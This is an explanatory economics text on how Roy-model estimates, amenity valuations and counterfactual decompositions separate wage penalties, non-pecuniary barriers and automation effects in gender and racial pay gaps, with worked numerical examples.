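The method measures changes, so the starting point has to be assumed. Hsieh and colleagues split the 1960 composite evenly, on a log scale, between the wage penalty and the education barrier, h. For white women lawyers and doctors the composite was about 10, which implies a wage penalty of 68 percent and an education that costs women roughly 70,000 times what it costs men. Nobody charged that much, and the number stands in for law schools that would not admit women at any price, so h is better read as a measure of exclusion than as a cost.

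The problem is reversed for secretaries, because a young white woman in 1960 was 24 times as likely as a young white man to be one. The model can match this only with a composite below 1, meaning that something subsidised women to do the job. Without a limit, the estimated subsidies to women's education exceed national income, so Hsieh and colleagues capped them.

The average composite barrier fell from about 7 to 3 for white women between 1960 and 2010, from about 8 to 3 for Black women, and from about 3 to 1.5 for Black men. To measure the economic effect, Hsieh and colleagues reran the model with the barriers fixed at their 1960 levels, while technology, schooling, preferences and the size of each group changed as they really had. Growth in market output per person was 41.5 percent lower than when the barriers fell. By themselves, falling barriers to human capital account for 36 percent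 of the growth and falling discrimination for about 8 percent.

Discrimination mattered more for who had a paid job. Its decline accounts for over half of the rise in labour force participation. The decline also lowered output per worker slightly, because some of the people it drew into paid work were less productive than those already employed.

Changes in preferences added almost nothing to growth. If women had avoided law in 1960 because they disliked it, the few women lawyers should have earned more relative to men than women did in other occupations, but they did not. The gender pay gap was no smaller in skilled occupations, and it did not shrink faster there as women entered them.

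The model fits changes in pay less well. Falling barriers account for 148 percent of the narrowing of white women's wage gap, and the full model predicts 177 percent of the actual narrowing, partly because it underestimates how much white men's earnings grew. For Black men, falling barriers account for 98 percent of the narrowing, and the full model predicts 143 percent. Because the full model overpredicts the narrowing by so much, it is a weak guide to how much of a change in the wage gap came from technology.

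A group's distribution across occupations is a better guide than its wage gap to how barriers affect output, because output depends mostly on how unevenly barriers fall across occupations. A penalty in law alone would move some women from law to teaching, but a 20 percent penalty in every job would lower their pay without moving them. *Supplement to "The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth"* (2019) reports that falling barriers still accounted for 33.5 percent of growth when all wage gaps were deleted from the data.

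Some later work leaves preferences out. In *Technical Change and the Demand for Talent*, Caunedo and Keller (2022) add capital equipment to the model and put everything that keeps women or Black workers out of an occupation into τ. They argue that leaving out preferences should matter little, since Hsieh and colleagues got nearly the same result for output with or without changes in preferences.

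This is reasonable for output but not for wage gaps. In the example of law and teaching, women's work is worth $26.32 an hour on average with either the penalty or the barrier, because the same women do the same jobs. With the barrier, women receive all of that and earn 1 percent less than men, but with the penalty, employers keep $3.76 of it and women earn 15 percent less. An economist who knows only that half of the women are lawyers would calculate a 25 percent penalty in both cases.

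### What if the assumptions are wrong?

Hsieh and colleagues reran their calculations with many of the assumptions changed. The share of growth in market output per person that they attribute to falling discrimination and barriers to human capital varies as follows:

| Assumption | Share of growth |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 41.5% |
| Women face no barriers in physically demanding jobs | 38.7% |
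| All differences between groups in 2010 reflect talent | 35.8% |
| Talent varies less between workers (θ is 4 instead of 2) | 32.2% |
| 22 percent of workers choose by taste instead of talent | 37.4% |
| Half of workers choose by taste | 28.3% |
| All workers choose by taste | 5.6% |
| Firms can hardly substitute one occupation's work for another's | 22.2% |

In their main estimate, Hsieh and colleagues assume an elasticity of substitution between occupations of 3, though they say they have no information on its value. With an elasticity near 1, the share of growth in market output explained by falling barriers drops by almost half, because fewer women leave home for paid work when barriers fall. They reply that the share of growth in total output, including work at home, hardly changes. That is a fair reply for total output, but less so for pay, which depends on who has a job in the market.

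The model assumes that white men face no distortions and measures every barrier relative to them, so it cannot tell a penalty on women from a premium for men. If employers also underpay white men, women's true penalty is larger than the estimate. If white men earn rents, some of the estimated penalty is really a premium that women do not get. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that machines tend to replace workers who earn rents. When a robot removes a rent that only men had, the estimated penalty on women falls even though women are treated no better.

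Hsieh and colleagues tested the opposite extreme, in which employers in 1960 favoured men and did not penalise women at all. Men's total pay would then have had to exceed the value of their work by several times national income. A penalty on women lawyers adds up to little because it drives most of them out of law, whereas employers must pay a premium to every man it attracts. The result rules out premiums alone, but not a mixture of modest premiums for men and smaller penalties on women.

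The formula assumes that the groups are equally talented. A difference in T, which sets the level of a group's talent in an occupation, has the same effect on shares and pay as a wage penalty. If θ is 2 and women's T in an occupation is half of men's, the formula gives a wage penalty of 29 percent even if there is none. Hsieh and colleagues reply that their growth result only requires differences in talent to stay the same over time. Even if every remaining difference in 2010 came from talent, the fall in barriers since 1960 would account for 35.8 percent of growth.

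They also cite scores on the Armed Forces Qualifying Test, which two large youth surveys used to measure ability. White men averaged 54.3 and white women 53.6 in the 1979 survey, and 55.5 and 57.4 in the 1997 survey. These scores are evidence against a general difference in ability between men and women, but they are weak evidence about talent for a particular occupation, and they can't be used to compare races because both groups are white. For race, the assumption is about talent at birth, so everything that happens between birth and a first job, including poverty, counts as a barrier to human capital.

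Technology can also change which talents an occupation needs. When machines take over lifting, women's relative talent for warehouse work rises, and this appears in the model as a fall in barriers. Hsieh and colleagues dealt with this by letting talent differences change freely in construction, policing, firefighting and most of manufacturing, and assuming no barriers there. The share fell only to 38.7 percent, because most of the gains came from women who became doctors, lawyers, scientists, professors and managers.

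The method depends on people choosing occupations by talent. If people are equally able in every occupation and choose only by taste, selection does not change the average talent of an occupation's workers, and the two kinds of data switch roles. Pay gaps within an occupation then reveal the penalty, and employment shares reveal preferences. Under this assumption, the same census data would give different results, with the fall in barriers accounting for 5.6 percent of growth and changes in preferences and barriers together accounting for about 20 percent.

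Two pieces of evidence suggest that people choose occupations more by talent than by taste. If taste dominated, women's relative pay should be higher in occupations where more women work. In 1980, young white women were 64 times as likely as young white men to be secretaries and a quarter as likely to be lawyers, yet the pay gap was nearly the same in both jobs. Hsieh and colleagues also used the careers of young white men to estimate the share of people who choose by taste. If many did, expanding occupations would have had to raise pay to attract people who liked the work less. Pay rose only slightly in those occupations, which implies that 22 percent choose by taste.

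This estimate assumes that technology and men's tastes for occupations change independently. A robot that takes over the hot, dangerous part of welding changes both, since it alters what a welder produces and makes the job more pleasant. If many technologies work like this, the 22 percent estimate could be too low or too high.

**Talents are independent and follow a Fréchet distribution.** If people who are good at one job tend to be good at others, much of the variation in pay within an occupation reflects general ability, and θ is higher than it looks. The estimated barriers then shrink. Suppose that women are a quarter as likely as men to hold a job and earn the same in it. The formula gives a penalty of 50 percent if θ is 2 but 29 percent if θ is 4. The data on pay put θ at about 1.5 and men's responses to wages put it at about 2.6, so Hsieh and colleagues used 2 as a compromise. (Models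 that allow correlated skills matter more for AI, which affects many occupations with similar work at once.)

The Fréchet shape also makes selection exactly cancel the effect of a penalty on average pay. With another shape, some of the penalty would remain in the occupation's pay, and an economist would mistake it for a difference in z. Hsieh and colleagues argue that relaxing this assumption would not change their main conclusion, because something must still explain why women and Black men moved into new occupations. This argument supports the claim that barriers fell better than it supports the division of those barriers into penalties, human capital and preferences, which relies on the exact formulas.

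### What the data can show without the formulas

Economists have long known that the Roy model is hard to identify without assuming a specific distribution of talent. The data show what a lawyer earns as a lawyer but not what the same person would have earned as a teacher, so many different distributions of talent fit the same data. *Sharp bounds and testability of a Roy model of STEM major choices* (2017) argues that this problem has held back versions of the model that assume only self-selection.

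Non-pecuniary factors may be easier to identify than wage penalties. Bayer, Khan and Timmins (2011), in *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation in a Roy Model With Common Nonpecuniary Returns*, developed estimators that allow each option to have a non-pecuniary value without assuming a shape for the talent distribution, and applied one to migration. According to *Identification and Estimation of Semiparametric Multilayered Sample Selection Models* (2026), Xavier D'Haultfœuille and Arnaud Maurel showed in 2013 that, for a choice between two options, the non-pecuniary part can be identified without an exclusion restriction. An exclusion restriction is a factor that affects which occupation people choose but not what they earn in it, such as living near a law school. Identifying how a worker's characteristics, including gender, affect earnings in each option does require such a factor or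 data on people who are almost certain to choose one option, and censuses rarely contain either.

Survey data can help check estimates of the composite barrier. Hsieh and colleagues calculated this barrier for Black men in 37 states and compared it with an index of white residents' racial prejudice, based on survey questions about topics such as interracial marriage and school segregation. Differences in the index statistically explain about 60 percent of the variation in the barrier across states. This is good evidence that the composite reflects real racial barriers. But the correlation doesn't show how much of the composite is a wage penalty, because more prejudiced states may also have had worse schools for Black children.

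The model also treats z as a fixed number, although a workplace may be hostile to women partly because few women work there. In *Occupational Segregation in a Roy Model with Composition Preferences*, Henry and Sidorov (2020) let the non-pecuniary barrier to an occupation rise as a worker's own group becomes a smaller share of it. Suppose that, on pay alone, 40 percent of women and 50 percent of men would choose engineering, in a workforce with equal numbers of both. With a moderate dislike of being in the minority, their formulas give 37 percent of women and 53 percent of men. The difference grows from 10 points to 16 because each woman who leaves makes the job less attractive to the women who stay. If a wage penalty caused the original difference, it also created the barrier, so removing the penalty would reduce the barrier too. A calculation that held z fixed would therefore understate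 the effect of equal pay.

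## How much of the gaps do amenities account for?

The barrier z in the Roy model cannot distinguish a dislike of evening shifts from harassment. Other economists start from the features of jobs and estimate how much pay workers give up for them. Their estimates of the share of the gender pay gap due to amenities range from under 40 percent to 85 percent. Amenities appear to account for a small share of the pay gap between Black and white workers in the United States.

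### Why safer jobs seem to pay more

Comparing the pay of jobs that have an amenity with the pay of jobs that don't usually fails to reveal the amenity's price. Bell (2024), in *Job Amenities & Earnings Inequality*, found that Americans in safer jobs earn more, not less. In a long-running national survey, a job that was one standard deviation safer came with an income 0.15 standard deviations higher. Controls for education, age and test scores reduced this to about 0.02 but did not turn it negative. This happens because workers with good prospects get jobs that are both safer and better paid. A surgeon's job is safer and better paid than a roofer's, but the difference in their pay doesn't show how much a roofer would give up to work on the ground.

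Economists use three kinds of evidence to get around this. Some use revealed preference, looking at which employers workers move to and stay with, because a low-paying employer that keeps its staff must offer something else. Others ask people to choose between hypothetical jobs that differ only in the listed features. A third group links surveys of working conditions to pay records and corrects for some workers having better offers than others.

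### Prices from working conditions

Bell's correction turns the usual regression round. Instead of using education to explain pay, it uses pay and amenities to explain education:

years of education = constant + δ × log pay + π × amenity

Education serves here as a rough sign of how good a worker's job offers are. Suppose the regression of education on pay and amenities gives a δ of 5, so that 10 percent more pay goes with half a year more education, and a π of 0.25, so that one more unit of safety goes with a quarter of a year more. If one job has one more unit of safety than another and pays 5 percent less, the two go with the same education, which suggests that they are equally hard to get. The price of a unit of safety is therefore π/δ, or 5 percent of pay. A worker's predicted education from this regression measures the worth of the whole package of pay and amenities. If a woman earns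 less than a man whose package is worth the same, she must be taking more of hers in amenities.

Darougheh, Dietrich and Olsson (2025), in *Workplace Amenities and the Gender Wage Gap*, applied this method in Denmark. They linked a 2021 government survey of working conditions to pay registers for about 13,000 workers, and used 51 of the survey's questions to measure 25 amenities. Women's hourly pay was 15.1 percent below men's. It was 12.8 percent below that of men with equally good amenities, so differences in amenities account for 85 percent of the gap. Men worked longer hours, spent more time on call and were exposed to more noise and vibration, all of which raise pay.

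Occupations account for only part of this. The raw gap falls from 15.1 to 9.2 percent when Darougheh and colleagues compare men and women in the same one of 448 occupations, so the choice of occupation accounts for 5.9 points. Within those occupations, women earn 6.4 percent less than men with equally good packages, half of the 12.8 percent. Schedules, including long hours, night work and commuting, make up about a third of the total effect of amenities but nearly two-thirds of the effect within occupations. People in the same occupation face similar noise and vibration but can have very different hours.

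In the Danish data, emotional involvement in the work is the job feature associated with the largest reduction in pay, 8.8 percent per standard deviation. Women's jobs have 0.42 standard deviations more of it than men's, so it alone accounts for about 3.7 points of the gap. Workers may be accepting lower pay in exchange for meaningful work. But if employers underpay nursing and teaching because women do most of it, nurses and teachers would earn little for their level of education, and the regression would attribute the shortfall to emotional involvement. Some of the 85 percent could therefore be a wage penalty.

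The method assumes that education affects how good a worker's offers are, but not how workers with equally good offers divide them between pay and amenities. In a 2025 survey of research on amenities, the economist Alexandre Mas wrote that the method requires workers' productivity to have no effect on their taste for amenities. Bell (2026), in *A Clarification Regarding NBER Working Paper 33643*, replied that productivity and taste can be related in any way. Bell is right about the formal assumption, and Mas dropped his claim from later versions of the survey. The assumption about education is still demanding, because people often choose a long training for the sake of the work it leads to. A student who spends years qualifying as a midwife, for example, probably wants that work in particular and not just better offers.

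### Gender and race in the United States

Bell estimates that amenities account for about two-thirds of the gender pay gap in the United States. In *The hidden trade-offs of nonwage job amenities for U.S. workers*, a column for the Washington research organisation Equitable Growth, Bell explains that women hold more of the jobs with regular schedules at almost every level of total compensation, and that workers must accept lower pay to get such schedules.

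Black workers, by contrast, have worse packages of pay and amenities overall, rather than lower pay in exchange for better amenities. This suggests that they face barriers to getting good jobs. The same is mostly true of people from poorer families. Higher pay for jobs with regular hours might therefore narrow the gender gap a good deal while hardly affecting the gap between Black and white workers.

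This finding covers only the amenities Bell could measure. The data on features such as safety describe an occupation as a whole, so a Black warehouse worker and a white one get the same score even if the warehouse is hostile to one of them. The small role of amenities in the racial gap is therefore not evidence that non-pecuniary barriers are small.

### Values from where people work

Morchio and Moser (2025), in *The Gender Pay Gap*, inferred the value of amenities from how workers and firms behaved, without observing working conditions directly. They used Brazilian records of 56 million workers in registered jobs between 2007 and 2014. Women earned 13.3 log points less than men, despite having more education.

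Their calculation has three steps:

- **Employer pay.** They compared the pay of the same person at different employers to find out how much each employer pays, separately for men and women. This part of pay differed by 11.3 log points between men and women. Of that, 8.9 points arose because women worked at lower-paying employers, and 2.4 because employers paid women less than men.
- **Employer rank.** In their model, job offers arrive at random and workers move when an offer beats their current package of pay and amenities. Better employers therefore keep more workers and grow larger, so size reveals rank.
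- **Amenity value.** Firms that make more profit from each worker recruit more, so size also reveals profit, and from profits the model gives the worth of each employer's package. Subtracting pay leaves the value of its amenities. An employer that is large despite modest pay must offer good ones.

Women's amenities were worth 6.7 log points more than men's, which leaves a 4.6-point gap in total compensation. The employers that rank highest for men, such as car manufacturers, also pay the most, while the public sector, which ranks highest for women, pays only average wages.

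Morchio and Moser then simulated an economy in which every employer offers the same amenities. The pay gap fell 48 percent, from 10.9 log points to 5.7, because women moved to more productive employers where mostly men had worked. The claim that compensating differentials explain half of the gap comes from this result. But the gap in total compensation rose from 4.2 to 4.6 log points, because women lost more in amenities than they gained in pay.

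The amenity value is still a remainder, like the barrier z. Among employers in the same sector and municipality, eight measurable features, including parental leave, flexible hours, workplace deaths and employer size, account for only 9 percent of the variation in amenity value for women. If women avoid a high-paying factory because the foremen harass them, the model gives the factory a low amenity value for women.

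### Values from stated choices

Datta Gupta, Gallen and colleagues (2025), in *Workplace Amenities and the Gender Pay Gap*, asked nearly a thousand Danish workers to choose one job from each of 30 pairs of invented jobs that differed in pay, hours, commuting distance and other features. To encourage honest answers, the researchers promised to send participants real vacancies that matched their choices. Women would give up more pay than men to avoid evening and on-call work, to work near home and to be able to change their hours for family reasons.

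Datta Gupta and colleagues added the value of these amenities to earnings. The gender gap narrowed from 21 to 18 percent when they used average values for men and women, and to 13 percent, a cut of 38 percent, when they valued each amenity separately for people who had it and people who didn't. Most of the larger cut therefore depends on people who have an amenity valuing it more than people who don't. They may value it more because they looked for a job that offered it, or because they have got used to it.

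The same researchers tried to infer from job moves how much workers value amenities, and found few differences between men and women. They caution against trusting that result because the data leave out many features of jobs, employers cannot offer every mix of pay and conditions, and workers do not get offers from every employer. Morchio and Moser's model explicitly accounts for scarce offers and the cost of amenities, but it depends on assumptions about how firms recruit.

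### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Gap | Share due to amenities | How the study measures it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datta Gupta and colleagues | Earnings, Denmark | 38% | Adds the value of amenities to earnings |
| Faberman and colleagues | Hourly pay, US | Nearly 40% | Models differences in how men and women value amenities |
| Morchio and Moser | Employers' part of pay, Brazil | 48% | Gives all employers the same amenities |
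| Bell | Income, US | About 67% | Compares workers with equally good packages |
| Darougheh and colleagues | Hourly pay, Denmark | 85% | Compares workers with equally good packages |

Two studies of the same country give 38 and 85 percent, so national differences are not the main reason for the spread. One reason is that the value workers place on an amenity differs from the pay they give up for it. In Bell's example, men want coffee in the break room and women want tea. If both cost the employer the same, this difference in taste doesn't affect pay, however strong it is. A worker who would give up 10 percent of her pay to avoid evening shifts may find a daytime job that pays only 3 percent less. Amenities then account for 3 points of her pay gap but add 10 points to her total compensation.

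The studies also measure different things. The Danish working-conditions survey covers noise, vibration and emotional involvement, which the choice experiment omits. The choice experiment uses earnings, which depend on hours worked, while the 85 percent refers to hourly pay. The American model isolates the effect of differences in taste, while the Brazilian simulation holds tastes fixed and changes the jobs.

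Some evidence casts doubt on whether workers trade pay for amenities at all when choosing between firms. Caldwell, Haegele and Heining (2026), in *Firm Pay, Amenities, and Inequality*, asked German workers to rank hypothetical offers from real firms that they would consider joining. High-paying firms had no worse amenities than others, and counting amenities increased inequality between firms, measured by variance, by about 20 percent. Sockin (2021), in *Show Me the Amenity*, measured fifty amenities from American workers' descriptions of their jobs and found that higher-paying firms offer better ones. In Brazil, by contrast, amenities offset almost all of the differences in pay between employers.

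These results weaken the idea that low pay is usually a sign of good working conditions. If the best-paying firms are also the most pleasant, a woman who cannot get into one misses out on both higher pay and better conditions. Amenities may still explain part of the gender gap, since Caldwell and colleagues also found that differences in how men and women value them explain part of women's move into lower-paying firms.

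### Preference or constraint?

Suppose three women each turn down an evening job at $30 an hour for a daytime job at $27. One likes having her evenings free. Another has to collect a child at five. The third knows that the evening supervisor harasses women. Pay records show the same 10 percent difference for all three, and each would say in a survey that the daytime job is worth at least $3 an hour more to her.

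A compensating differential therefore doesn't prove that a worker chose freely. It also makes total compensation hard to interpret. Adding $3 to the mother's pay makes her look as well off as a father who earns $30 in the evening job, but she gives up the $3 to solve a problem he doesn't have, because his wife collects their child.

Morchio and Moser say that their estimates may reflect constraints from outside the labour market, and Darougheh and colleagues leave the question open. Danish evidence on childbirth suggests that care is a large part of the explanation. Datta Gupta and colleagues found that after a first child, women's chance of working evenings fell by 12 percentage points from about 50 percent, their chance of working very long hours halved, and they worked closer to home. Men's jobs hardly changed. Ten years later, mothers worked at firms that paid over 2 percent less than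 their firms before the birth, but this difference almost disappeared in comparisons of firms with similar amenities.

Mothers did not get all the job features they wanted, though. They did as much on-call work as before and were no more likely to have jobs where they could change their hours for family reasons. Employers may offer these features only in bundles, so that a mother who wants a short commute also has to take on-call shifts.

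Faberman and colleagues found that American women were 11 percentage points more likely than men to refuse a job that meant moving house, whatever it paid, and 10 points more likely to refuse one that doubled their commute. The differences were similar among people with no children at home, so children at home are not the whole explanation. Some women without children at home may care for parents or plan to have children, so this does not show that the rest of the gap is a matter of taste.

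Hostility is the hardest cause to detect. Darougheh and colleagues left out survey questions about infrequent past events, such as bullying, because they did not expect such events to affect pay. A woman who left a building firm after coworkers bullied her would appear in their data as someone who took lower pay in exchange for less noise and vibration.

### Pay gaps and job quality under automation

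Automation changes working conditions as well as pay, so the pay gap can narrow while women's jobs get worse. Suppose shops adopt software that changes shifts at a day's notice, and raise pay by 5 percent to keep their staff, most of whom are women. The gender pay gap narrows, but a woman who would have given up 10 percent of her pay for a fixed schedule is worse off. The gap can also narrow without making anyone worse off, as when a robot takes over work with vibrating tools and men lose only the extra pay that made up for the vibration.

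In Morchio and Moser's simulation of a law requiring employers to pay equally able men and women the same, the pay gap falls by about three-quarters. The gap in total compensation falls only from 4.2 to 3.1 log points, partly because firms that can no longer pay men more offer them better amenities instead.

Remote work has the opposite effect. Faberman and colleagues simulated its spread in two ways, by making workers value it more and by making it cheaper for firms to provide. In both cases the gender pay gap widened, because women moved further towards jobs with good amenities and men towards more productive ones. The gap in employment narrowed, because low-paying jobs became worth taking for women who would otherwise have stayed out of work. American figures since the pandemic fit this pattern. The pay gap widened in 2023 and 2024, while the gap in labour force participation fell from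 11.5 percentage points in 2019 to 10.5 in 2024. Much else changed in those years, so remote work may not be the cause.

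## How is the counterfactual decomposition carried out?

To separate the effect of technology on wage gaps from the effects of wage penalties and non-pecuniary barriers, economists estimate unit wages, penalties and barriers at two dates. They then set one of these back to its earlier value, solve the Roy model again, and compare the resulting counterfactual wage gap with the actual one. An invented economy with two occupations shows how the calculation works and where it can mislead.

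### From data to barriers and unit wages

Occupation A is routine work, such as data entry, and occupation B is abstract work, such as planning. Women and men are equal in number and talent (T is 1 for everyone and θ is 2). In B, women receive 20 percent less than the value of their work (τ is 0.2) and face a barrier z of 0.75. Automation then lowers the unit wage in A from $10 to $8 and raises it in B from $10 to $12, while the penalty and the barrier stay the same.

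An economist sees only where people work and what they earn:

| | Share in B | Average pay in A | Average pay in B | Average pay overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, before automation | 50.0% | $25.07 | $25.07 | $25.07 |
| Men, after automation | 69.2% | $25.56 | $25.56 | $25.56 |
| Women, before automation | 26.5% | $20.67 | $27.56 | $22.49 |
| Women, after automation | 44.8% | $19.08 | $25.44 | $21.92 |

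Men face no penalty or barrier, so their figures give the unit wages. When θ is 2, the unit wage is men's average pay in the occupation times the square root of their share in it, divided by 1.77. For B after automation, this is 25.56 × √0.692 / 1.77, or $12. The women's figures then give the barrier and the penalty, as they did for lawyers and teachers. The barrier z is 20.67/27.56, or 0.75. For the penalty τ, 1 − τ is √(0.265/0.50) × (27.56/25.07), or 0.80. The figures after automation give the same penalty and barrier.

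Real studies do this for many more occupations. Hsieh and colleagues infer unit wages from the occupations of young white men. Caunedo and Keller also measure part of the technology directly, as the falling cost of each occupation's equipment. In their main counterfactual, they change only the cost of equipment and hold everything else at its 2000 level.

In the example, the wage gap rises from 10.8 to 15.4 log points, an increase of 4.5. All figures are rounded after calculation, so some sums are off by 0.1. The gap is the difference between the log of men's average pay and the log of women's, because the model gives average pay directly. The more usual measure, the difference in average log pay, would rise from 11.7 to 16.4.

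### What happens if nobody moves

The direct effect is the change in the gap when automation changes unit wages but everyone keeps their occupation. Men earn half of their pay in each occupation, so their gains in B cancel their losses in A and their average pay stays at $25.07. Women earn 68 percent of their pay in A, so their average pay falls by 7 percent, from $22.49 to $20.91. The gap would reach 18.1 log points, so the direct effect is +7.3 log points.

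About 19 percent of men and 18 percent of women move from A to B. Compared with staying put, moving raises men's average pay by 2.0 percent and women's by 4.8 percent, and the gap falls back to 15.4 log points. The reallocation effect is therefore −2.8 log points. Valuing the moves at the old unit wages and changing the unit wages afterwards gives −2.7 for reallocation and +7.2 for the direct effect, so the order of these two steps hardly matters here.

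Nearly all of the reallocation effect's apparent benefit to women is extra pay for putting up with the barrier in B. Satisfaction, which is pay times z, takes the barrier into account. Moving raises women's average satisfaction by 1.9 percent and men's by 2.0 percent, so it does not narrow the satisfaction gap. That gap grows from 19.3 to 29.3 log points, almost entirely because of the direct effect.

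### Switching the penalty and the barrier off

The same model can show what automation would have done if women had faced only the penalty, only the barrier, or neither:

| What women face in B | Wage gap before | Wage gap after | Satisfaction gap before | Satisfaction gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty and barrier | 10.8 | 15.4 | 19.3 | 29.3 |
| Penalty only | 9.9 | 14.3 | 9.9 | 14.3 |
| Barrier only | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12.3 | 18.0 |
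| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With neither a wage penalty nor a non-pecuniary barrier, women and men hold the same jobs, so automation changes their pay equally. With only the barrier, the wage gap barely moves, because the few women in B earn a third more than the women in A. But the satisfaction gap, which wage data alone would not capture, grows by almost 6 points because the better-paid work is now in B, which is hostile to women.

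An economist who only wants to know what automation did, with the penalty and barrier fixed, does not need to estimate either of them. Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, work with ratios of new values to old ones. In the example, the new share of women in B is their old share times the squared change in B's unit wage, divided by the sum of the same product over both occupations:

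(0.265 × 1.2²) / (0.735 × 0.8² + 0.265 × 1.2²) = 0.448

The exponent is 2 because θ is 2, and for the same reason average pay in each occupation changes by the square root of the denominator, which is 0.92. The old share already reflects the penalty, the barrier and any difference in talent, so the calculation is the same whichever of them kept women out of B.

The decomposition's most reliable result is the effect of given changes in unit wages. Removing the wage penalty is less certain because it requires an estimate of the penalty's size, and that estimate depends on assuming that the groups are equally talented and that men face no distortions.

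### Automation first or penalty first?

Suppose that employers in B also stop underpaying women between the two dates, but the barrier remains. The gap then falls from 10.8 to 1.0, a change of −9.9 log points. How much of this is due to automation and how much to the end of the penalty depends on which one the economist changes first:

| Method | Automation | End of the penalty | Interaction | Total |
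|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation changes first | +4.5 | −14.4 | | −9.9 |
| Penalty ends first | 0.0 | −9.8 | | −9.9 |
| Each change alone, plus interaction | +4.5 | −9.8 | −4.6 | −9.9 |
| Average of both orders | +2.2 | −12.1 | | −9.9 |

Ending the penalty narrows the gap by 9.8 points under the old technology and 14.4 points under the new one. Automation raises pay in B, where the penalty applies, relative to A, so the same 20 percent penalty costs women more. Hsieh and colleagues use the order in the top row of the table. They hold barriers at their 1960 levels, so they measure the effect of the fall in barriers under the technology of the later years.

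The interaction is the part of the total that neither change produces alone. In the example, it is −4.6 points, because ending the penalty also prevents automation from widening the gap. A method that changes the forces one after another adds the interaction to whichever force changes last. Biewen (2012), in *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects*, criticised such methods for this and proposed a formula that reports the effects of single changes and the interactions separately, so the results don't depend on the order.

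Interactions also appear in the large studies. In the growth results of Hsieh and colleagues, the separate shares for human capital barriers and discrimination add up to 43.7 percent, but the two changes together account for only 41.5 percent. Reducing either barrier moves the most badly misplaced workers into better occupations, so reducing the other as well adds less growth. For labour force participation, the separate shares of 24.9 and 56.2 percent add up to less than the 90.4 percent of the increase that the two changes account for together.

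Caunedo and Keller split the growth in output per worker that cheaper equipment generated into three parts. Changes in output per unit of labour, with the allocation of workers fixed, account for 91 percent of the growth, and changes in the allocation, with output per unit of labour fixed, account for −10 percent. The interaction between the two accounts for the remaining 19 percent.

### Averaging over the orders

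Some economists avoid choosing an order by averaging each factor's contribution over all possible orders. This method is based on the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a joint gain among players whose contributions depend on who else is playing. Shorrocks (2013), in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*, presented it as a general way to decompose measures such as inequality. *Shapley-Value Decompositions of Changes in Wage Distributions* applies it to changes in the whole distribution of wages. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, recommend it for economic models whose parts interact, and list uses ranging from racial differences in wealth to the take-up of disability insurance.

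With two forces, the method splits the interaction in half. With more, the contribution of a force is a weighted sum over every combination of the other forces:

sum of [k! × (n − k − 1)! / n!] × [gap with the combination and the force − gap with the combination alone]

Here n is the number of forces and k is the number in the combination. Take the 15.4-point gap after automation, and compare it with an economy that has the old technology, no penalty and no barrier, where the gap is zero. With three forces, the weight is 1/3 if none or both of the others are present and 1/6 if one of them is. Automation adds nothing to the gap when it is the only force, 4.4 points when the penalty is present, −0.05 when the barrier is present and 4.5 when both are. Its contribution is

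(1/3 × 0) + (1/6 × 4.4) + (1/6 × −0.05) + (1/3 × 4.5) = 2.2 log points

The same calculation gives 12.1 points for the penalty and 1.0 for the barrier.

Audoly and colleagues show that this is the only method that satisfies four conditions. The contributions add up to the total, the order makes no difference, a force that never affects the outcome gets zero, and the contributions scale and add in the same way as the outcome. These properties are useful, but they don't make the result a causal effect. In the example, the method assigns 2.2 points to automation, but no order of events produces that number. Automation would not change the gap in an economy that treated men and women equally, and would change it by 4.5 points in the economy that actually existed.

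The result also depends on the starting point. If the decomposition covers the change in the gap between the two dates, with the penalty and barrier in place throughout, automation gets all 4.5 points because it is the only force that changed. The method also needs one model run for every combination of forces, so 10 forces need 1,024 runs. Audoly and colleagues suggest grouping forces to reduce the number.

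With only two or three forces, reporting the interaction separately is more informative than averaging it away. Averaging is more useful when there are too many forces to interpret all their interactions.

### When unit wages respond to workers' moves

So far, the unit wages in the example have stayed at $8 and $12 wherever people worked. This would be right only if customers could perfectly substitute one occupation's output for the other's. Otherwise, when workers move from A to B, B's output becomes more plentiful and its price falls, while A's output becomes scarcer. A general equilibrium analysis includes this response, and a partial equilibrium analysis leaves it out.

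To find the general equilibrium, an economist guesses the unit wages, works out where people would choose to work, and calculates the unit wages that firms would pay for that much labour in each occupation. If these differ from the guess, the economist adjusts the guess and repeats the calculation until the two agree. For the example, firms' demand for labour can take the form

unit wage in B / unit wage in A = D × (labour in B / labour in A)^(−1/ε)

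where labour counts talent as well as heads, D measures the demand for B's work relative to A's, and ε is the elasticity of substitution between the occupations. Suppose that automation raises D by half, so that B's unit wage would be 1.5 times A's if everybody stayed in their old occupation. The gap then depends on how the unit wages respond:

| | Unit wage in B relative to A | Wage gap |
|---|---|---|
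| Before automation | 1.00 | 10.8 |
| After automation, nobody moves | 1.50 | 18.1 |
| Workers move, unit wages do not respond | 1.50 | 15.4 |
| Workers move, ε = 3 | 1.36 | 14.3 |
| Workers move, ε = 1.33 | 1.26 | 13.5 |

The two elasticities are those that Hsieh and colleagues and Caunedo and Keller use between occupations. The direct effect is 7.3 points in every case, but the reallocation effect grows from −2.8 points without the response to −3.8 with the higher elasticity and −4.6 with the lower. In this example, the partial equilibrium calculation overstates the widening caused by automation, giving 4.5 points compared with 2.7 under the lower elasticity. General equilibrium analysis also needs an estimate of the penalty, even when the penalty is frozen, because the economist must know how much work women do in B as well as what they receive for it.

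Carpena and Galle derived a formula for how a fall in production costs affects unit wages when machines improve in some occupations more than others. In a simplified version with one group of workers, it is

relative change in unit wage = [(σ − ψ) / (κ + σ − 1)] × relative change in cost

σ is how easily machines replace workers within an occupation, and ψ is how strongly customers respond to a lower price. κ has the same role as θ, so workers move more easily when it is higher. Better machines lower an occupation's relative unit wage if σ is larger than ψ and raise it if ψ is larger. With the paper's illustrative values of 1.95 for σ, 1.34 for ψ and 2.9 for κ, a 10 percent fall in an occupation's relative cost lowers its relative unit wage by about 1.6 percent. If κ is 1, the lowest value possible in the model, the fall is about 3 percent. Mobility therefore spreads the loss, partly onto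 workers in the occupations that people move into.

Changes in barriers also affect unit wages. In the example, with ε at 3, ending the penalty after automation draws women into B and lowers B's unit wage from 1.36 to 1.32 times A's. Men work mostly in B, so this affects their wages too. Hsieh and colleagues estimate that falling barriers for women and Black men left white men's wages 11 percent lower than they would otherwise have been.

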